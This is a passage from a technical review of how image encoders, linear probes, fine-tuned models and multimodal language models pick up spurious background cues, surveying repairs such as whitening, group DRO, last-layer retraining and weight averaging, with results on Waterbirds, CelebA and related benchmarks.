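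They also calculate the weights that whitening produces in a simple model with very many images and even more noise dimensions. If the object and background features both have a noise variance of 0.01 and agree 90% of the time, the object contributes 0.97 to a typical score and the background 0.02, however large the background feature is.

The result depends on the object being as easy to recognise as the background. In this model, whitening gives the same weights as ordinary least-squares regression, which favours the more reliable feature. If the object feature had a noise variance of 1, the background feature had none and the two agreed 95% of the time, the object would contribute 0.16 and the background 0.76. Whitening removes the advantage of larger features but does not help when the object is much harder to recognise than the background.

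On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 13.5 points higher with whitening than with no preprocessing, and 23.6 points higher than with standardisation. Whitening also helped on CelebA, but made no significant difference on MultiNLI. MultiNLI tests whether one sentence follows from another, and its spurious feature is the presence of negation words such as "not". Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a large-scale feature and may sometimes be needed for the task.

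All of these experiments used an encoder that had first been fine-tuned on the same dataset. The gains are therefore only indirect evidence about probes on frozen foundation models, whose embeddings have not adapted to the dataset's correlation.

### Retraining with group labels

Other repairs change how much the training images count. Sagawa and colleagues introduced group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss:

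minimise over f: max over g of E[loss(f(x), y) | group g].

Training alternates between shifting weight towards the groups with the highest loss and improving the classifier on the reweighted data. Once waterbirds on land have the highest loss, they dominate the objective, even though they make up only 1.2% of the training images.

Setlur and colleagues applied group DRO to a linear classifier on frozen CLIP embeddings. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose to 93.23%, from 70.71% with an ordinary linear probe. Average accuracy fell from 98.75% to 94.40% because the background no longer helped with the common combinations. The method needs a group label for every training image, so someone has to record the background as well as the bird.

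Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed Deep Feature Reweighting, or last-layer retraining, in 2022. It needs fewer group labels because it keeps the encoder and only fits a new linear classifier to a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group. Putting weight on the background gives no overall advantage in this dataset, since it helps with half of each class and hurts equally with the other half.

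The balanced dataset can be very small. In the version of Waterbirds that Holstege and colleagues used, the validation set contains 13 waterbirds on land, so a balanced sample has at most 52 images. They draw ten such samples, fit a classifier to each and average the results. Adding whitening improved this method further on Waterbirds. They cite the 2022 paper and another from that year by Izmailov and colleagues as evidence that retraining the last layer is often enough, but note later work in which it was not.

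The table shows the results of last-layer retraining on four frozen encoders. The CLIP and SigLIP 2 results come from Zaazou and Thomas. The DINOv2 results come from *A^2* (Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick, 2026), a study of how well encoders locate objects. ViT-S is the smallest DINOv2 model and ViT-G the largest.

| Encoder | Ordinary probe, average | Balanced data, average | Ordinary probe, worst group | Balanced data, worst group |
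|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 79.8% | 93.4% | 61.6% | 91.3% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | 83.6% | 94.6% | 67.4% | 92.2% |
| DINOv2 ViT-S | 88.7% | 92.4% | 72.7% | 90.4% |
| DINOv2 ViT-G | 97.8% | 98.1% | 92.8% | 96.4% |

With CLIP, replacing the probe's weights while keeping the same encoder raises accuracy on the worst group by almost 30 points. Most of the ordinary probe's errors on that group therefore come from its weights, not from missing information about the bird in the encoder's output.

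### Finding counterexamples without group labels

Group labels are expensive, and developers often do not know in advance which feature will be spurious. Several methods therefore use a model's mistakes to find likely counterexamples. Automatic Feature Reweighting, for example, weights each image in proportion to exp(−γp), where p is the probability that an ordinary classifier assigned to the correct class. With γ = 4, an image with p = 0.1 counts about 30 times as much as one with p = 0.95. Zaazou and Thomas report that this weighting raised worst-group accuracy to 89.1% for CLIP and 91.3% for SigLIP 2, close to the results with balanced data. The method still needs some group labels to choose settings such as γ.

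Zhang and Ré use the mistakes of the zero-shot classifier to train an adapter, a small network that transforms the embedding u:

f(u) = W₂ max(0, W₁u).

W₁ reduces the embedding to a shorter list of numbers and W₂ expands it again. The prediction is the class whose text embedding is closest to f(u), as in zero-shot classification. An ordinary adapter learns only to bring images closer to the text embedding of their class. Zhang and Ré observed that this can leave two groups of the same class far apart, so they added a contrastive loss and trained the adapter in four steps:

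1. Compute the embeddings and zero-shot predictions for all the training images.
2. For each class, pair an image that the zero-shot classifier gets wrong with several that it gets right. The wrong one is often a counterexample.
3. Find the images from other classes whose embeddings are closest to the first image.
4. Train the adapter to pull the images from step 2 together and push those from step 3 away. At the same time, keep each image close to its class description, with as many zero-shot errors as correct predictions in each batch.

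The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for two CLIP encoders.

| Classifier | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 36.6% | 25.7% |
| Linear probe | 7.9% | 65.9% |
| Ordinary adapter | 60.8% | 78.4% |
| Contrastive adapter | 83.7% | 86.9% |

The contrastive adapter can be trained without group labels, but Zhang and Ré used group labels in the validation data to choose its settings. Even with 100 training images, only one of which came from the smallest group, it beat zero-shot classification by 20.8 points. On a dataset of animal subclasses without such an imbalance, the contrastive adapter with the ResNet-50 scored 62.0% on the worst group, below the ordinary adapter's 70.7%. Focusing more on zero-shot errors is therefore most useful when those errors come from a strong correlation in the training data.

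Setlur and colleagues instead use CLIP's ability to recognise backgrounds to produce group labels. In their method, Prompting for Robustness, a person first describes the spurious feature in words, and CLIP predicts its value for every labelled image. Each image's class label and predicted background determine its group. The method then uses group DRO to train a linear classifier on these predicted groups.

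On Waterbirds, the method reached 91.05% on the worst group, about 2 points less than group DRO with the true groups. On CelebA it reached 88.05%, compared with 54.84% for an ordinary probe. Setlur and colleagues prove a bound in which mistakes in predicting the spurious feature add directly to the worst-group error. The method therefore suits features that a model recognises well and a person can name, such as water, better than features nobody has noticed, such as the traces a scanner leaves in its images.

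Setlur and colleagues also applied their method to chest X-rays. Doctors treat pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, by inserting a chest drain, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. The researchers had GPT-4V, an older multimodal model, mark whether a drain was visible in 2,400 X-rays. An ordinary probe on the embeddings of MedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, was 76.10% accurate on average and 51.79% on the worst group. Their method raised worst-group accuracy to 68.55% and left the average almost unchanged. GPT-4V's marks also define the groups in this evaluation, so its mistakes make both worst-group figures less certain.

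### Training data without counterexamples

All of these methods need some counterexamples in the labelled data. Zaazou and Thomas removed them by making bird and background match in every training and validation image. The worst-group accuracy of an ordinary linear probe fell from 61.6% to 24.5% for CLIP and from 67.4% to 21.9% for SigLIP 2.

When the correlation is perfect, a classifier of birds and a classifier of backgrounds fit the labels equally well, so the choice between them depends only on the training method's bias. In a noise-free version of the earlier example, with an object feature of ±1 and a background feature of ±5, the object contributes 1/26 of the max-margin classifier's score and the background 25/26. Whitening cannot solve this, because as the agreement approaches 100%, the formula of Holstege and colleagues gives two equally noisy features the same weight, and the average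 score of a counterexample is zero.

The other repairs fail because the minority groups contain no examples. Group DRO cannot raise the weight of an empty group, and last-layer retraining cannot draw a balanced sample when a group is empty. Methods that look for mistakes will find only blurred or unusual birds on their usual backgrounds. Prompting for Robustness would fill the missing groups only with images whose background the model had misidentified. Zaazou and Thomas left last-layer retraining and Automatic Feature Reweighting out of this test because earlier work had established that both fail without the minority groups.

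### Encoders whose probes resist the correlation

Some probes avoid the Waterbirds correlation even with ordinary training. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, planned to use the dataset to test whether sparse autoencoders could isolate a spurious feature. Their measure was

(a_removed − a_correlated) / (a_balanced − a_correlated),

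where a_correlated and a_balanced are the accuracies of probes trained on correlated and balanced data, and a_removed is the accuracy after removing the components linked to the spurious feature. They abandoned the measure because DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer did "not seem to catch the spurious correlation in the first place". If the two probes are about equally accurate, the denominator is close to zero and the measure is mostly noise.

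This observation appears in an appendix without figures or an explanation, and it concerns overall accuracy. The average accuracies in the table of encoders support it for large DINOv2 models. With ViT-G, balanced data improved average accuracy by only 0.3 points, although it improved worst-group accuracy by 3.6. The observation is harder to reconcile with the SigLIP 2 results, where balanced data improved the average by 11 points. Dhimoila and colleagues used the original SigLIP, which may partly explain the discrepancy, as may differences in how the two teams fitted their probes.

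An encoder that does well on Waterbirds may also still do poorly on other datasets. Rammohan and colleagues tested the same encoders on Spawrious, a set of AI-generated pictures of dogs in different settings, and on two sets of animal photographs from MetaShift. In the MetaShift sets, each animal appears with different objects or surroundings in the test pictures than in the training pictures. The table gives worst-group accuracy, except for the set of eight animals, where it gives worst-class accuracy. The Spawrious results are for its hard version with many-to-many correlations.

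| Classifier | Waterbirds | Spawrious | Cats and dogs | Eight animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-S, linear probe | 72.7% | 25.0% | 56.0% | 63.2% |
| DINOv2 ViT-G, linear probe | 92.8% | 52.4% | 76.8% | 75.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, zero-shot | 46.9% | 82.1% | 88.8% | 58.8% |

The DINOv2 ViT-G probe beats zero-shot CLIP by 46 points on Waterbirds but trails it by 30 on Spawrious. A poor representation of dogs probably doesn't explain the Spawrious result, since last-layer retraining raised the score from 52.4% to 73.9% with the same encoder. Cropping the pictures around the regions a small DINOv2 model attended to most raised the ViT-S probe from 25.0% to 58.1%, which suggests that the surroundings caused many of its errors.

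### Why zero-shot classifiers and probes differ

The two kinds of classifier get their correlations from different sources. Zero-shot weights depend on the associations that words acquired during pre-training, so the wording of the descriptions matters greatly. With CLIP models that use a ViT-L/14 encoder, Zhang and Ré measured a zero-shot worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 25.7%, Rammohan and colleagues 46.9%, and Setlur and colleagues 59.38%. Rubinstein and colleagues reached 83.6% with species names. The pre-training data also varied between some of these models, but none of the four results relied on labelled bird pictures.

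A probe replaces those associations with the correlations in its own training data. In Zaazou and Thomas's tests, CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 51.3% zero-shot on the worst group. A probe scored 61.6% when its training data had a 95% correlation, but only 24.5% when the correlation was perfect. A probe trained with labelled counterexamples can partly correct what the class descriptions get wrong, but one trained without them can learn a stronger spurious correlation than the descriptions contained.

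On CelebA, the training data hurt worst-group accuracy more than the text descriptions did. Only 1,387 of the 24,267 blond people in the training set are men. Zhang and Ré found that a CLIP ResNet-50 had a worst-group accuracy of 74.0% zero-shot and 11.9% with a linear probe. For ViT-L/14, the figures were 62.1% and 28.3%. "Blond hair" is a common phrase for a visible feature, so the text encoder probably represents it much better than "landbird". On Waterbirds, where the class names are poor descriptions, ViT-L/14 had higher worst-group accuracy with a linear probe than zero-shot.

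Some of the variation between probes comes from class imbalance rather than backgrounds. Most Waterbirds training images show landbirds, so an ordinary probe may favor "landbird" when an image is ambiguous. Holstege and colleagues avoid this by giving both classes equal total weight in training. Without such a correction, a score like the ResNet-50 probe's 7.9% on Waterbirds may reflect both a bias toward the more common class and reliance on the background.

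## What fine-tuning keeps from pre-training and what the new data decide

A linear probe picks up the correlations in its labelled data even though the encoder beneath it stays fixed. Fine-tuning changes the encoder too. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found little support for the idea that pre-training on billions of varied images stops a fine-tuned model from relying on backgrounds, even though those images include many exceptions to the usual pairings of object and background. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that pre-training helps a fine-tuned model with kinds of input that the fine-tuning data lack, but does not correct biases within those data.

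### In-support and out-of-support shifts

The rule depends on whether the shift is out-of-support, meaning the shifted data contain something new, or in-support, meaning they contain only familiar combinations in different proportions, as in Waterbirds. Suppose a classifier is fine-tuned to tell cats from dogs on data where 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. If the data it is later used on are mostly outdoor cats and indoor dogs, the shift is in-support, because the fine-tuning data contained some of each. A model that learned to rely on whether the animal is indoors or outdoors will still make many errors.

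Now suppose that all the fine-tuning photographs show cats and dogs by day, and the new photographs show them at night. This shift is out-of-support. A model trained from scratch may depend on daylight in ways that never showed up in training, whereas a pre-trained model may start with features that work in any light.

### A theorem about starting weights

Cohen-Wang and colleagues derived the rule from logistic regression, a linear classifier trained to minimise

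L(w) = Σ log(1 + exp(−y w · x)),

where x is an input, y is its label (+1 or −1), w is the list of weights, and the sum runs over the fine-tuning data. Pre-training enters only through the initial weights, w₀. The theorem assumes that the inputs lie in a subspace W, so that in some directions they do not vary at all. It also assumes that the loss has a minimum, which rules out data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly. With a suitable learning rate, gradient descent then converges to

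ŵ = w* + P w₀,

where w* lies in W and depends only on the fine-tuning data, and P w₀ is the part of the initial weights orthogonal to W.

The proof uses two facts. Each training step adds a weighted sum of the training inputs to w, so it never changes the part of w that is orthogonal to all of them. Inside W, the loss has a single lowest point, and gradient descent reaches it from any starting point.

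An example with three numbers illustrates this for birds. Let b describe the bird in a photograph and s the scene, each +1 for water and −1 for land. Let t describe the outline of a bird in a pencil drawing, and be 0 for any other image. All the fine-tuning images are photographs, so t is always 0 in the fine-tuning data. Suppose that waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, and that b matches the label 80% of the time because many birds are hard to see. Suppose also that s matches the label 95% of the time, independently of b within each class. The best weights for b and s are then their log odds, ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for the bird and ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the scene.

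| Initial weights (b, s, t) | Weights after fine-tuning | Photo of a waterbird on land | Drawing of a waterbird on blank paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained: (3, 0, 2) | (1.39, 2.94, 2) | −1.55, wrong | 2, right |
| Random: (0.1, −0.2, −0.1) | (1.39, 2.94, −0.1) | −1.55, wrong | −0.1, wrong |

The pre-trained classifier did not use the scene and would have given the waterbird on land a score of 3. Fine-tuning removed that advantage completely because the photographs determined the weights on b and s. The advantage on drawings remained because the photographs did not affect the weight on t.

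### Four artificial shifts

Real networks are not linear, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the rule by modifying ImageNet in four ways.

| Shift | Type | Fine-tuning images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | In-support | Half have a tint specific to their class, half a random tint | All have a random tint |
| Class frequency | In-support | 500 classes are common and 500 are rare | The frequencies are reversed |
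| Unseen tint | Out-of-support | No added tint | All have a random tint |
| Flip | Out-of-support | Upright | Upside down |

Two pre-trained vision transformers, one of them CLIP, were fine-tuned and compared with a model of the same size trained from scratch. The pre-trained models had substantial effective robustness (accuracy beyond what their score on unshifted data predicts) on both out-of-support shifts, but almost none on the in-support shifts. This fits the ColoredCOCO results, in which fine-tuning made CLIP rely on the background colours.

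There were two exceptions. When CLIP started from its zero-shot classifier and was trained only lightly, it kept some effective robustness to the spurious tint, but its accuracy was generally lower on both the original and the shifted images. Pre-training also helped more when 90% of the fine-tuning images had their class's tint. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that randomly tinted images were so rare in that data that the shift was close to out-of-support.

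The theorem allows for this. If b and s agreed in every photograph, and both matched the label 95% of the time, the data would fix only the sum of their weights, at 2.94. The split would depend on the starting weights, and the pre-trained classifier would end with 2.97 on the bird and −0.03 on the scene. It would then classify waterbirds on land correctly. In theory, a few photographs where b and s disagree are enough to fix both weights, but gradient descent learns slowly from them when they are rare, so some of the initial advantage can remain after a training run of ordinary length. A probe that starts from zero or random weights lacks this advantage.

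### Splitting the natural test sets

Natural shifts usually mix familiar and new inputs. This may be why some of the 55 pre-trained models mentioned earlier beat the baseline, set by 78 models trained from scratch, by a wide margin on ImageNet-Sketch but hardly at all on ImageNet-V2. The largest of them had a billion parameters, and its pre-training data contained two billion image-text pairs, so size alone did not ensure a large gain on both datasets.

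To see whether new kinds of input explain the difference, Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell ImageNet pictures from those in each shifted test set. They used its output to estimate how likely a picture is under each distribution:

p_ref(x) / p_shift(x) = [p(ref | x) / p(shift | x)] × [p(shift) / p(ref)].

Here "ref" stands for ImageNet and "shift" for the shifted set. A picture went into the in-support part if this ratio was at least 0.2. For the sketches, that means a probability of at least about 28% that the picture came from ImageNet.

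| Test set | In-support images | Out-of-support images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1,920 | 8,080 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 162 | 50,727 |
| ImageNet-R | 588 | 29,412 |

On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, the pre-trained models had much higher effective robustness on the out-of-support images than on the in-support ones. The difference shrank but remained large when the researchers reweighted the images to make both parts equally difficult. The in-support result for sketches is fragile because it rests on 162 unusually realistic pictures, each counting for 0.6 percentage points.

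The pattern did not hold on ImageNet-V2, where the models had little effective robustness on either part. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that its pictures all look much like ImageNet's, so models may lose accuracy there because the pictures are harder, which pre-training would not fix. A classifier can also tell two collections apart by small differences that don't matter for recognising objects, so pre-training may not help even on pictures that this measure counts as out-of-support.

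### Satellite images

If pre-training and methods for correcting bias address different failures, combining them should fix more errors than either does alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried this on satellite images, training on images from 2002 to 2012 and testing on images from 2016 and 2017. They measured accuracy in the region where the model was least accurate, so a high score required good performance both on later years and in regions with few training images.

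Pre-training (a CLIP ResNet-50) and last-layer retraining on balanced data each improved effective robustness, and combining them improved it most. The two methods corrected mostly different images, and the combination corrected most of both sets. These results do not fully separate the two methods' effects, because the retraining used validation images that also came from a shifted distribution and could have helped with more than regional balance.

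In a second test, small photographs had both a spurious tint and an unfamiliar black border. The corrections from pre-training and from randomised tints overlapped more than in the first test, perhaps because every test image had both problems. Using both methods together gave the highest accuracy on the shifted images, but not the highest effective robustness.

### Sixty-four photographs

The rule also suggests that a fine-tuning set can be small and narrow if it is free of bias, because pre-training can supply the variety. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on hair colour in CelebA. They used an image editor to change blond hair to brown or black, and other hair to blond, in photographs of women. A mask confined the changes to the hair. Because each photograph appeared with both blond and non-blond hair, age, hairstyle and other attributes were uncorrelated with the label.

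Fine-tuning a CLIP ViT-B/32 on just 64 of these images gave high average accuracy, and higher worst-group accuracy than fine-tuning it on all of CelebA. The worst group is normally blond men, and the 64 images included no men. Models trained from scratch on edited images also became more robust, but needed many more images to reach similar accuracy. Fine-tuning on 64 unedited photographs of women, half of them blond, also worked, but less well.

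Part of this success may come from the zero-shot classifier that CLIP started with. Zhang and Ré had found that zero-shot CLIP does far better than a linear probe on CelebA's worst group. Training used a single batch of 64 images and passed through it 16 times, so it made only 16 updates and may have left much of that classifier intact.

### Learning from a few counterexamples

Results from language models seem to contradict the rule. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) examines models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the models' training data, when two sentences share most of their words, one usually follows from the other, so word overlap is a spurious cue. The HANS test set contains pairs for which this cue fails.

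A BERT model trained from scratch scored 49.9% on HANS, about the same as guessing. The pre-trained version scored 62.5%, and RoBERTa-large, a bigger model with ten times as much pre-training text, scored 77.1%. These models are long outdated, but the explanation for their higher scores is still useful. The 393,000 training pairs included 727 counterexamples in which the second sentence used only words from the first but did not follow from it. When Tu and colleagues removed the pairs with the most word overlap among those where the second sentence did not follow, most pre-trained models fell to nearly chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random pairs did not lower their scores.

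Pre-trained models therefore learned more from counterexamples but still needed them. Pre-training also helped less when the counterexamples were complicated. On a paraphrase task with 247 counterexamples, most of which required close attention to word order, pre-trained models scored between 36.1% and 42.6%, compared with 40.6% for BERT trained from scratch. Training time also mattered, since accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth pass through the data, while accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs levelled off after about the third.

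Cohen-Wang and colleagues compare this to their experiment with 90% class-specific tints, in which pre-training may have helped the model generalise from rare exceptions. That reading is reasonable, but it makes the difference between the two kinds of shift a matter of degree. A combination that makes up 0.2% of the training data is in-support by definition, but a model may have seen too few examples to learn it without help from pre-training.

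### What the theorem leaves out

In the theorem, pre-training only sets the starting weights for fixed inputs, but in a deep network it also supplies the features. In the bird example, suppose a better encoder makes b match the label 99% of the time instead of 80%. The best weight on the bird then rises from 1.39 to ln 99 = 4.60. This exceeds the weight of 2.94 on the scene, so the classifier gets waterbirds on land right even though the correlation between bird and background hasn't changed.

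This helps reconcile the rule with the high worst-group scores of probes on the largest DINOv2 model. Such an encoder can improve accuracy on both the original and the shifted data, so its effective robustness can stay near zero even as errors fall on birds shown against the wrong background.

In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita (2026) analysed a simple kind of multi-layer linear network and found that the relative size of the initial weights in different layers also affects how well the network reuses and refines its features. Smaller initial weights in the earlier layers allowed it to do both.

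A model can also keep harmful responses from pre-training. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model pre-trained on ImageNet, where "tennis ball" is a class, remained highly sensitive to tennis balls after fine-tuning on ten unrelated classes. A model trained only on those ten classes was not. If the fine-tuning data contain no information about how to treat a cue, the model keeps its earlier response, whether helpful or harmful.

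Zero-shot use lies outside the theorem altogether, because there are no fine-tuning data to override the initial weights.

### Feature distortion

Even what the new data leave alone may not survive intact. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, showed that fine-tuning can damage good features for inputs unlike the training data. They studied a linear encoder B followed by a linear classifier v, whose output is v · Bx. For one example with squared error, the gradient for the encoder is

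∂L/∂B = 2(v · Bx − y) v xᵀ.

Because of the factor xᵀ, the encoder changes only in directions that the training inputs cover. The classifier adapts to the changed features but applies to every input.

Suppose the encoder computes B₁x₁ + B₂x₂, the classifier multiplies the result by v, and the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂. Pre-training has found a perfect encoder, with B₁ = B₂ = 1. If x₂ is 0 in all the fine-tuning data, a linear probe keeps the encoder fixed and learns v = 2, which gives the correct output for every input.

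Fine-tuning from v = 0 changes v and B₁ together. With very small steps, v² − B₁² stays at its initial value of −1, so training ends at v ≈ 1.25 and B₁ ≈ 1.60. Their product is 2, so the model fits all its training data. But B₂ is still 1, so for the input (0, 1) the model outputs 1.25 instead of 2.

The remedy is to fit a probe first and then fine-tune everything. In the example, the probe sets v to 2, which brings the error to zero, so fine-tuning changes nothing. With imperfect features some error remains, but fine-tuning tends to change the encoder less. The table gives accuracies for the three methods.

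| Test | Fine-tuning | Linear probe | Probe, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data, average of 6 datasets | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
| Shifted data, average of 10 test sets | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
| DomainNet: from sketches to photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| Satellite images: from North America to Africa and Europe | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10.1: a close repeat of the original test | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |

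Fine-tuning did better than the probe where the shift was small. It also did better when Kumar and colleagues used a weaker pre-trained encoder, scoring 71% on unfamiliar kinds of animal compared with the probe's 66%. But the probe did better on average, with 67.1% compared with fine-tuning's 61.3%, even when they stopped training early at a point chosen by accuracy on the shifted data.

Direct measurements only partly support the theory. Fine-tuning moved the features of familiar animals by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar ones by 0.0167. The features of familiar animals moved more, as predicted, but the difference is small for a theory in which features outside the training data's span do not move at all. The evidence for the remedy is clearer, since fitting a probe before fine-tuning cut both distances to about 0.001.

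A later paper, *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026), argues that probing first only delays the distortion, and reports about as much distortion as with ordinary fine-tuning. It instead studies giving the inner layers a smaller learning rate throughout.

Fitting a probe before fine-tuning addresses the loss of pre-trained features. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that neither this nor starting from the zero-shot classifier gave extra effective robustness on their in-support shifts. A probe fitted to biased data already contains the bias when fine-tuning begins.

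### Averaging old and new weights

Another approach is to fine-tune as usual and then move partway back. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, proposed WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of the zero-shot model, θ₀, and the fine-tuned model, θ₁:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁.

The result is a single network, so running it takes no more compute than running either original. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks normally produces a useless network, but these two share a starting point, and accuracy stays high along the line between their weights. The table shows results for a large CLIP model, ViT-L/14, fine-tuned on ImageNet.

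| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| New linear classifier only | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| Whole model fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Weights averaged, α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% |

On both measures, the averaged model beats the two models it combines, partly because they make different mistakes. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned only the classifier, the fine-tuned classifier was more confident on ImageNet and the zero-shot one was more confident on most of the shifted sets, so the average tended to follow the better model in each case.

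Averaging also makes the choice of training settings less risky. Models trained with two different learning rates could differ by 0.3 points in accuracy on ImageNet but by up to 8 points on the shifted sets, so a developer who checked only ImageNet could not have told which learning rate would do better on the shifted sets.

### Tests on newer encoders

In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on each of eight ImageNet variants, all much smaller than ImageNet itself, and tested each model on the other seven. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for ViT-B/16 models that started from a zero-shot classifier.

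| Encoder | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, then averaging |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, trained on LAION-2B | −37.4 | −23.2 |
| CLIP, trained by OpenAI | −31.2 | −14.4 |
| SigLIP | −21.3 | −4.3 |
| SigLIP 2 | −25.7 | −7.3 |

Averaging reduced the damage but did not prevent it. More pre-training data increased the loss for the smaller ViT-B/32, from 7.3 points with 100 million LAION images to 33.0 with two billion. In a related experiment, where the models already had a good ImageNet classifier before the new round of fine-tuning, probing first barely helped (the LAION-2B model lost 37.1 points instead of 38.1). A badly initialised classifier therefore cannot be the main cause of the collapse.

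The size of these losses depends heavily on the training recipe. With a different optimiser and a much smaller learning rate, the same LAION-2B model lost 4.8 points instead of 38.1. Fine-tuning therefore does not inevitably cause such a collapse, although this model and OpenAI's still ended up the least robust of the ViT-B/16 models.

Other recent tests found limits to averaging. *Infusing fine-grained visual knowledge to Vision-Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned SigLIP on product photographs and found that averaging preserved its general abilities but lost some of the new specialisation. Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on DomainNet sketches in *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025). In their preliminary comparison, none of the existing robust fine-tuning methods matched the zero-shot model on photographs, paintings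 and clip art. *MERGETUNE* (2026) continues training the fine-tuned model so that it combines better with the zero-shot one. With averaging, this raised a CLIP linear probe's accuracy on shifted ImageNet tests from 57.4% to 60.2%.

### When averaging removes a spurious cue

Unlike probing first, averaging can help with bias in the fine-tuning data, because the zero-shot model was not trained on those data. In the bird example, averaging the pre-trained weights (3, 0) and the fine-tuned weights (1.39, 2.94) gives weights of about 2.19 on the bird and 1.47 on the scene. A waterbird on land then scores 0.72, so the model labels it correctly.

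*Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) attributes the gains from averaging the pre-trained and fine-tuned models to the mix of features they have learned. In one example, the pre-trained model has learned two core and four spurious features, and the fine-tuned model has learned one core and six spurious features. Combining the models helps if their spurious features differ, because those features will often point to different wrong classes, so no single wrong class dominates.

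Averaging helps much less if both models rely on the same cue. Had the pre-trained weights been 1 on the bird and 2 on the scene, the average would be 1.19 and 2.47, and the waterbird on land would still score −1.28. Averaging is therefore likely to help less with ponds, which also appear with ducks in web photographs, than with a tint or logo found only in the fine-tuning data.

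## Background and context errors in multimodal language models

A multimodal language model answers questions about an image in ordinary text, rather than choosing from a fixed list of classes as zero-shot classifiers, probes and fine-tuned classifiers do. Many of these models contain an encoder such as CLIP or SigLIP, and can inherit its association between ducks and water. They also learn associations from text, such as that a duck has two legs.

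### From the image encoder to the answer

In a typical design, an image passes through three parts:

1. The image encoder turns each patch of the image into an embedding.
2. A small network, the projector, maps these embeddings into the space in which the language model represents words. The results are called visual tokens.
3. The language model receives the visual tokens, followed by the question, and generates the answer word by word.

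A spurious cue can enter through the visual embedding. If pre-training linked the word "mallard" to ponds, the visual tokens for any blurred bird on a pond may indicate a mallard. A cue can also enter through the language model's expectations, which can override an accurate embedding.

*MM-SpuBench* (2024) gives a formal argument for the first route. If an attribute is strongly correlated with an answer in images but only weakly in text, the correlation carries over to the combined model. The argument assumes that text is varied enough to have no strong correlations of its own, which is doubtful for familiar objects.

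Swapping the background, as in the tests of image classifiers, can help to tell the two kinds of error apart. If a model reports four legs on a five-legged puma whatever the background, it is relying on a remembered fact. Some errors could be of either kind. *SpurLens* (2025) reports that a bird feeder was the strongest cue for making LLaVA, an open multimodal model, report a bird that was not there. The model could have learned this association from images or text, because feeders accompany birds in both.

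### MM-SpuBench

MM-SpuBench takes its images from ObjectNet and several ImageNet variants. It includes pictures for which a CLIP ViT-L/14 did not rank the true class among its first few guesses but did rank it in the top 10 or 40, depending on the source. GPT-4V then identified misleading attributes and wrote 2,400 multiple-choice questions covering nine kinds of cue, including background, co-occurring objects, relative size and viewing angle. In one example, a person holds a boot over a bathroom sink, and a model calls the boot "a container for liquids".

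In 2024, GPT-4V answered 80.9% of the questions correctly and Claude 3 Opus answered 77.2%, where guessing would give 25%. LLaVA-1.6 scored 32.6% with a 7-billion-parameter language model and 74.7% with a 34-billion-parameter one. GPT-4V did better on questions about backgrounds (83.6%) than on relative size (67.6%).

These long-superseded scores are weak evidence about backgrounds. The questions have no matched pictures without the cue, so a model may fail because the object is hard to recognise. The pictures were also selected because CLIP got them wrong, which puts LLaVA at a disadvantage because it uses a CLIP encoder. GPT-4V, which scored highest, wrote the questions.

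### SpuriVerse

In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started with 55,911 questions from existing benchmarks, of which GPT-4o answered 11,225 incorrectly. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to spurious cues, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. In one of these cases, an umbrella led the model to infer that it was raining on a sunny day.

For each case, an image generator made ten pictures with the cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. Yang and colleagues kept the case if the cue lowered accuracy by at least 30 percentage points for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max. This left 124 cases, each with its original question and ten synthetic pictures containing the cue.

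The table shows 2025 results for seven of the 15 models tested. The ordinary questions are a random sample from the same source benchmarks.

| Model | Original questions | Synthetic pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2% | 34.6% | 80.6% |
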